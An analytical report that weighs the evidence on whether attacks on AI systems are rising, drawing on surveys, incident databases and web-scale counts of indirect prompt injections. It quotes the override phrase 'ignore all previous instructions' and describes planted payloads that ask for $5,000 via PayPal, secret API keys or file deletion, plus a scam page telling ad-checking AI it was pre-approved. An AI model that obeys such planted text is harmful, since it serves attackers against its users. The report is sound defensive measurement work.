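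A test this small can't show whether the tracker is accurate enough to count something rare. Suppose 10 of the 362 incidents in 2025 were attacks on models. A labeller that found all 10 but wrongly included 2% of the other 352 would report 17 attacks. A test of 10 incidents would miss a 2% error rate about four times out of five. MIT plans a larger test and will then relabel the whole database.

### Two surveys of organisations

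In a press release headed "AI Breaches on the Rise", HiddenLayer (2024) reported that 74% of organisations definitely knew they had had an AI breach in 2024, up from 67% a year earlier. The release is dated 4 March 2024, which must be a mistake, probably for 2025, because the survey covers the whole of 2024.

The company surveyed 250 IT leaders. If the earlier survey was the same size and both samples were random, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two results is

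1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 250 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 250) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of 15, so the reported rise of seven points may be chance. The press release doesn't give the size of the earlier sample. For seven points to exceed the margin of error, that sample would have needed about 440 people.

The survey has bigger problems than sampling error. HiddenLayer sells products that scan models and detect attacks on them, so it benefits if companies believe that breaches are common. It also doesn't explain in the release how it chose its respondents or what they understood by a breach. Respondents attributed their breaches to malware in models from public repositories (45%), chatbots (33%) and third-party applications (21%). A chatbot breach could be a prompt injection, or perhaps an employee pasting confidential text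 into the wrong window.

The malware figure is surprisingly high. If the 45% refers only to organisations that had a breach, about a third of all organisations surveyed had downloaded a harmful model. JFrog had found only about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run unwanted code, and most of those weren't attacks. Both findings could be true if a few harmful models were very popular, but JFrog found little sign of that.

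By contrast, a second survey, by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, found no change in the share of organisations reporting any AI incidents, which was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. The survey covered business leaders in many countries, though not in China.

Part of the gap between 74% and 8% must come from differences in the survey questions. Stanford HAI cites the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An organisation that found malware in a downloaded model and deleted it might truthfully report a breach but no incident. IT leaders may also know about problems that business leaders never hear about. In HiddenLayer's survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report a breach, for fear of damage to their reputation.

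Among the 8% of organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This could mean that incidents are becoming concentrated in organisations that use AI heavily, but these percentages are less certain than the overall share because only a small part of the sample had incidents. The incidents also include ordinary failures, so even a reliable increase wouldn't show that attacks increased.

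### Planted instructions on the open web

Indirect prompt injections on public web pages are easier to count, since anyone can search for them. *What is prompt injection?*, published on the security company Kaspersky's research website, Securelist, describes an early count. The researchers looked for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" through several search engines and in Kaspersky's own collections of emails and scam pages. They found just under a thousand pages with such wording.

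Job seekers had hidden praise for themselves in their CVs, and a few companies had done the same for their products. Other people were protesting against AI or making jokes. The researchers found no spam email or scam page that used prompt injection for a malicious purpose.

Kaspersky's press release of 13 August, *Indirect prompt injection* (2024), calls this a "growing trend", but the researchers had measured the number of pages only once. Their data over time covered Google searches for the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which had risen sharply that summer after the phrase became a popular reply to suspected bots.

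Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they rejected more than half, since many pages only discuss or quote prompt injections. For example, an article on the subject by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note telling AI agents not to obey its examples.

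The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so many site owners had put the same text on dozens or hundreds of pages.

Most of the difference between these 9,676 pages and the thousand or so from 2024 comes from the way the two studies searched. The team looked up older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive and found that 5,672 of them already contained an injection a year earlier, in about October 2024.

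The older copies don't show how fast injections spread after that. Khodayari and colleagues found copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the pages, and 65.8% of these copies contained an injection. The total would have grown by half in that year if nobody had removed an injection. But they started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they missed any page whose owner had removed one before then. Removal seems to be common, since about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone when they revisited the pages in January 2026. If site owners remove a third of all injections in a year and others add as many new ones, the total stays the same and the older copies give the same result.

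The purposes of the injections were also less alarming than the total suggests. With two further sources, which find servers by scanning the internet directly, the team had 15,387 injections in all. Some had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
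| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but the most common example, an instruction telling the model to return random numbers, might come from a site owner who wants AI companies to stop copying the site. In the Common Crawl data, about four-fifths of the injections came from the sites' own operators rather than from outsiders who had added them through a comment or listing.

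To see how often such text works, the team had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The closed commercial models followed the instructions in five of 800 runs. An agent with access to email or payments could do more damage with a single mistake than a model that only writes summaries.

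The search missed injections with unusual wording and any page that shows its instructions only to AI systems, as Tenable's did, so the count is a minimum. The missed injections are probably the more carefully made ones.

### A 32% rise, and attacks with a criminal purpose

In April 2026 Google reported that the number of malicious injections it found in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unlike the other teams, it repeated the same search on several editions of the archive. A program searched for suspicious phrases, Google's Gemini model classified them by purpose, and people checked the results.

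This is the best evidence of growth in attacks on the open web, but it covers only three months, all well after 2024. Google also didn't publish how many injections it found. If the injections were independent, the first search would need to have found about 90 for a 32% rise to exceed chance at the usual 95% level. But they aren't fully independent. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, the 157 injections that tried to make a model run a destructive command came from only 24 hosts, so one or two site owners could change such a total considerably.

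The archive's monthly editions also vary in size, between two and three billion pages according to Google, which doesn't say whether it corrected for this. An edition with 2.6 billion pages would contain about 30% more injections than one with two billion, even if injections had become no more common on the web.

It's also not entirely clear what the 32% refers to. Google used "malicious" for attempts to steal data or destroy files, while Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also includes search manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. The category must be small under Google's narrower definition, because the company saw only a small number of attempts to steal data. It found few signs of advanced methods, and most of the injections seemed to come from individuals playing pranks or experimenting. Google still expects such attacks to become more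 common and more sophisticated.

The same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One contains a PayPal link with instructions to send $5,000, and others ask for a secret API key or tell the model to delete files. At least some look more like jokes or puzzles. One asks for a poem about corn, and another asks for the word "cows" to be added to summaries. The text that asks for the API key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests.

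Sewani writes that every case ends when "a real-world action executes", but he documents only the planted text and names no victim and no agent that obeyed. He also takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found similar repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found. People copying a popular phrase from each other would also produce this pattern.

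A case from December 2025 is a more convincing example of crime, because the seller was plainly dishonest and the injection served the fraud directly. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text, meant for AI systems that check advertisements, claiming that a compliance team had already approved the product. Kaspersky's researchers found nothing like this when they looked through a collection of scam pages in August 2024.

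Unit 42 concludes from this and other cases that attackers are now using the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such a text got past a real advertisement checker. Kaspersky and Unit 42 also searched different data, so scammers may have used the technique in 2024 somewhere Kaspersky didn't look.

### How a count can rise while the risk falls

The number of attacks in a database is the product of three quantities:

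recorded attacks = *N* × *r* × *d*

where *N* is the number of AI systems in use, *r* is the average number of successful attacks per system in a year, and *d* is the share of these attacks that someone records. An invented example shows how far they can diverge:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful attacks per 100 systems | 5 | 4 |
| Successful attacks | 500 | 800 |
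| Share recorded | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded attacks | 100 | 240 |

The database shows a 140% rise in attacks, but the true number has risen by 60%, and the risk to each system has fallen by a fifth. A company deciding whether to install an assistant needs the risk per system, but an insurer or a police force may care more about the total.

Researchers can raise a count of attacks by finding ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which increases *d*, or by adding demonstrations of their own. JFrog found such demonstrations when it looked into the "malicious" models on Hugging Face. Attackers can lower the count, for instance by hiding injections from web crawlers, and so can victims who don't disclose breaches.

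Nobody has measured *r* for any kind of AI across a whole year. Laboratory results suggest that it could rise or fall. AISI's experts needed far longer to jailbreak some newer models than older ones, which should reduce the number of successes per attempt. But an agent that handles email and payments gives attackers more reason to try, and one successful attack can do its user more harm than a chatbot's bad answer.

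### Predictive and generative AI

The largest count of attacks on any AI system in this period is for predictive AI. ID.me reported more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, over five times as many as all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ID.me counted attempts against one company, while the web study counted texts that might never reach a vulnerable model. But it suggests that evasion is much more common in practice than AI incident records imply. Spammers and phishers have evaded filters for decades, and most people call this fraud, not an attack on AI.

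Nobody can show from public figures that evasion increased in 2024, because the companies that run spam filters, phishing detectors and face checks hold the relevant records and publish single figures instead of comparable yearly ones. The 100 altered phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, for example, came from one detector's queue.

Outsiders can much more easily observe prompt injections on public pages, because they can read the same pages as the model. They can't observe injections in private emails and documents, and only the providers see most jailbreaks.

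The limited evidence suggests that attacks changed more after 2024 than during it. In 2024, researchers showed that planted text could steal data from several widely used products, but the companies reported no victims and Kaspersky found no criminal use. The scam page with a message for advertisement checkers followed in December 2025, and the reported loss of $200,000 in May 2026. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but in both someone was trying to take other people's money, unlike in the jokes and CVs of 2024.
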